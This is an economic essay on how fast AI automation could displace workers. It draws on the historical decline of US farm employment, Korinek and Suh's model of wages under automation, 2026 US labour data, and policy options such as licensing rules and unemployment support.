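According to the US Department of Agriculture, farms employed 41% of American workers in 1900. The share fell to 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and about 2% in 2000. Tractors, harvesters and better seed eliminated most jobs in the country's largest industry, yet unemployment in 2000 was only 4%.

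Few farmers had to change jobs in mid-career, at least at first. Their children became factory hands, clerks and typists instead. The American workforce grew by about two thirds between 1900 and 1930, so farming's share of jobs fell much faster than the number of farm workers, which fell by little more than a tenth. Retirement alone could have accounted for that. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year, so the occupation can shrink by a quarter in a decade without anyone losing a job.

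People leaving farms could find other work because factories and offices were hiring, and because farm machines couldn't do those jobs. When hiring collapsed in the early 1930s, the farm population rose for a few years as people moved back to farms. Farming's share of employment fell fastest between 1945 and 1970, during the post-war boom. Even then, many sharecroppers in the South lost both their work and their homes when landowners bought mechanical cotton pickers.

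The move out of farming therefore depended on growing sectors offering work that the new machines could not do, and on farm jobs disappearing slowly enough for young people to do most of the adjusting. Either condition could fail in an AI transition.

### New jobs made of old tasks

Economists usually analyse automation by task. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more workers for the tasks people still do. New technology creates new tasks as well, such as repairing tractors. Wages rise if these two gains outweigh the displacement.

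In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason to doubt that new tasks will protect people from AI. They divide work into very small tasks, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. At this level, a new job is only a new combination of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing an instruction, reading the output and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI that could do every small task, which economists call artificial general intelligence (AGI), could also do a new job as soon as somebody invented it.

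This argument seems right about a complete AGI but less conclusive about the years before one exists. A system may do each part of a job well but combine the parts unreliably, which would leave new jobs to people for a while.

AI could also hit many office occupations at once. A bookkeeper who loses work to AI may find that insurers and law firms have cut their clerical staff too. The consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs. Only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining. Most of the declining jobs are in office support, sales and transport, while much of the growth is in health care, construction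 and management.

Spread over ten years, 11 million moves come to 1.1 million a year, or less than 1% of the workforce. If they had to happen in three years, the rate would be 3.7 million a year. Nursing schools and apprenticeship schemes could not easily triple their intake that fast, and hospitals might not have enough vacancies.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh's model shows how speed affects wages. Machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and people can do any of them. Tasks are complements, as in the weak-links model. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output per worker *Y* and the wage *w* are proportional to

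*Y* = 1 / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]

*w* = (1 − Φ)² × *Y*²

where *K* is capital per worker. Automation has opposite effects on the two parts of the wage. It raises *Y*, because plentiful machines take over from scarce workers, but it lowers 1 − Φ, because the same number of workers must crowd into fewer tasks. The formulas hold until Φ reaches *K*/(1 + *K*). Beyond that point workers are no longer scarcer than machines, and a person earns only what an equivalent machine would.

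Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital and machines doing 61% of tasks, which gives workers 66% of income. The table applies the formulas to these values, with output and wages both starting at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, same capital | Wages, same capital | Wages, twice the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 119 |
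| 90% | 131 | 36 | 37 |

If capital doubles while automation goes from 61% to 80%, wages rise by 19%. If the same automation arrives before any new capital, wages fall by more than half, although output rises. Capital that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double. The same technology could therefore raise wages if it arrived over two decades but cut them sharply if it arrived in three years.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

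| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human tasks shrink by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

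In the last scenario, the economy ends up with plenty of work for people, but only after they spend several years on much lower pay. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of the same scenarios, also stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

When some tasks always remain for people, wages collapse in the long run if human tasks shrink faster than capital can grow. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year, so wages would keep rising even if human tasks shrank by 12% a year, about seven times the pace since 1950. In the weak-links arithmetic, a 12% pace also goes with explosive growth when the elasticity is 0.5, so explosive growth need not lower wages. But 18% is very fast for an economy that has to build power stations and chip factories. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would collapse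 if human tasks shrank by more than 5% a year.

A fixed supply of land and minerals worsens the outlook for wages. If these resources earn a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. AI that speeds up invention improves the outlook, because better technology raises the return to every input, including labour.

The model leaves out much of what makes displacement painful. In the model, workers move between tasks instantly and nobody is unemployed. A single representative household owns all the capital, so it still collects the profits when its wages collapse. Most real workers own little capital, so their income would fall with their wages.

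### American jobs and pay in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's explanation: "They're not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

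So far this looks more like the move out of farming than a sudden collapse. The fall is about 0.6% a year, slightly faster than the decline in the number of farm workers between 1900 and 1930. By the retirement calculation above, employers could have produced this fall while replacing three quarters of the workers who retired. Other sectors were growing at the same time.

It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. White-collar employment also began to fall when ChatGPT was only five months old, before many firms could have reorganised around it. Comparing industries gives better evidence. In those where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.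 This comparison is imperfect, because the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

New graduates seem to bear much of the harm. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by how exposed their field of study is to AI. It reports that for the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. Most of these graduates do find work, so other sectors are absorbing them, but often at lower pay.

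*Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Mamede, 2026) describes a study of customer-service teams in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced staff. Firms may still hire fewer beginners, because each one gets more done.

Other studies find no effect on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI by how people used Claude. They found no detectable change in employment in the most exposed occupations, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter lost the most, while top earners showed no significant loss. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues also reported no effect on employment.

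A study of whole occupations could easily miss a hiring slump. If beginners make up 5% of an occupation and firms hire a fifth fewer of them, total employment falls by only 1% in the first year. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the Census Bureau's finding of large losses among graduates in well-paid fields. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises during the pandemic, and the end of those raises could explain some of what Edlich and Slok attribute to AI. Their data also stop before the much more capable models of 2026.

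Standard statistics can also err in the other direction. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* says these statistics are poor at capturing jobs that new technologies create, so the growing sector may be somewhat larger than it appears.

### Labour's shrinking share

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share.

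Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) uses a different measure, labour's share of income in businesses outside farming, which fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the latest drop. AI may have contributed to the last percentage point or two of the decline, but so may market power or a good year for profits.

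Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. If national income grows by 5% and labour's share slips from 50% to 49.6%, total pay still rises by about 4%. None of the evidence from 2026 shows the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, in which hourly pay would fall across most occupations while output grew quickly.

Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence of AI adding jobs. But according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he also saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers, and warned that quick changes would be hard to adjust to. Both statements fit the figures, which show a slow loss of entry-level jobs. That loss could be the first stage of something faster, or it could end when interest rates fall.

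### Rules that slow AI down

Laws and professional rules can slow displacement by requiring a person to do the work. For instance, a licensed doctor must sign a prescription, however good the software is. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that established firms lobby for longer patents and licensing requirements that keep new competitors out, and that non-compete clauses stop knowledge from spreading.

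Frey's historical examples suggest that institutions which suit one technology can hold back the next. Japan's economy was organised around steadily improving existing processes, and by 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Japan fell behind when innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases had made IBM sell its software separately and had broken up the telephone company AT&T, which gave new firms room to build the computer and internet industries. Japan's property crash and ageing population also hurt its economy, so institutions explain only part of the difference.

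What Frey regards as obstruction could sometimes help workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, a society can reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even when machines could do them. If it reserves enough of these jobs, wages keep growing. Slowing automation also gives capital time to catch up, but the country gives up more output each year. A government that wants both growth and high wages therefore has to choose how fast to let automation proceed.

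Licensing is a clumsy way to make that choice, because the workers it is supposed to protect may be unable to move into new jobs. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A rule that keeps AI out of nursing would also keep out displaced office workers until they qualified. Such rules also don't protect people who have not yet been hired. A law firm can obey every rule about who may practise law and still hire half as many trainees.

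### Institutions that fall behind

Education shows how a transition could move faster than institutions can adapt. Students who began a four-year computer science degree in autumn 2022 chose it weeks before ChatGPT came out, and graduated in 2026 into the market that Palmer describes. No university could have warned them in time. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, today's first-year students face the same problem.

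Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which helps someone moving between similar jobs but is far too short for an office worker who needs two years to train as a nurse. If jobs disappeared in many occupations at once, a government that relies on taxing wages would also lose revenue just as it needed to spend more.

*Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, by the think tank CFG, recommends that the European Union test its institutions against a scenario in which AI becomes able to automate half of knowledge work within three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 years that planners commonly assume. CFG does not predict this scenario, and it acknowledges that European unemployment was only 5.8% in 2025. The exercise would cost little, and most of the resulting recommendations, such as faster certification, would also be useful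 in a slow transition. The scenario concerns what AI can do, and job losses would probably come later.

Governments can send money much faster than they can create suitable jobs. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues in an essay that Irwin and Brown describe that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in care, education and public services.

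### Is 2026 a turning point?

Perez regards populism and new giant monopolies as typical of the turning point midway through a technological revolution. Creative destruction leaves many victims, and populist movements draw on their resentment. Her main parallel is the 1930s, when support for Hitler and for communism grew before governments built the welfare state and the post-war financial order.

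American politics in 2026 seems at first to fit this description. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out partly swung the November midterm elections. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Barr's warning about monopoly also fits. He contrasted a future in which competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" with one in which a handful of companies and their investors keep most of the gains.

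Public anger about AI only partly fits Perez's explanation, which is that people turn to populism after new technology has destroyed their livelihoods. AI has displaced few workers so far, and much of the anger is about data centres and children, or about jobs people expect to lose. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Populism and giant technology companies were both prominent years before ChatGPT, so neither can show that AI has brought about a turning point. They may fit Perez's own view better, since she thinks the turning point belongs to the whole computer revolution, but signs that last for a decade or more are little help in dating it.

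In Perez's scheme, a turning point ends with reform that spreads the gains, so such reform would be a better test than resentment. Sperling's plan would count as such reform, but it is still a proposal. According to Transformer, the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Even if he signed it, a law that restricts AI would not necessarily spread AI's benefits.

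Past reforms also took a long time to work. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, in 1890, but the government did not break up Standard Oil until 1911. Social Security became law in 1935 and paid its first monthly pensions in 1940. Delays like these were tolerable when an industry took a generation to shrink. A three-year transition would include at most two federal elections, and the winners of the second might be too late to do much except compensate people who had already lost their jobs.
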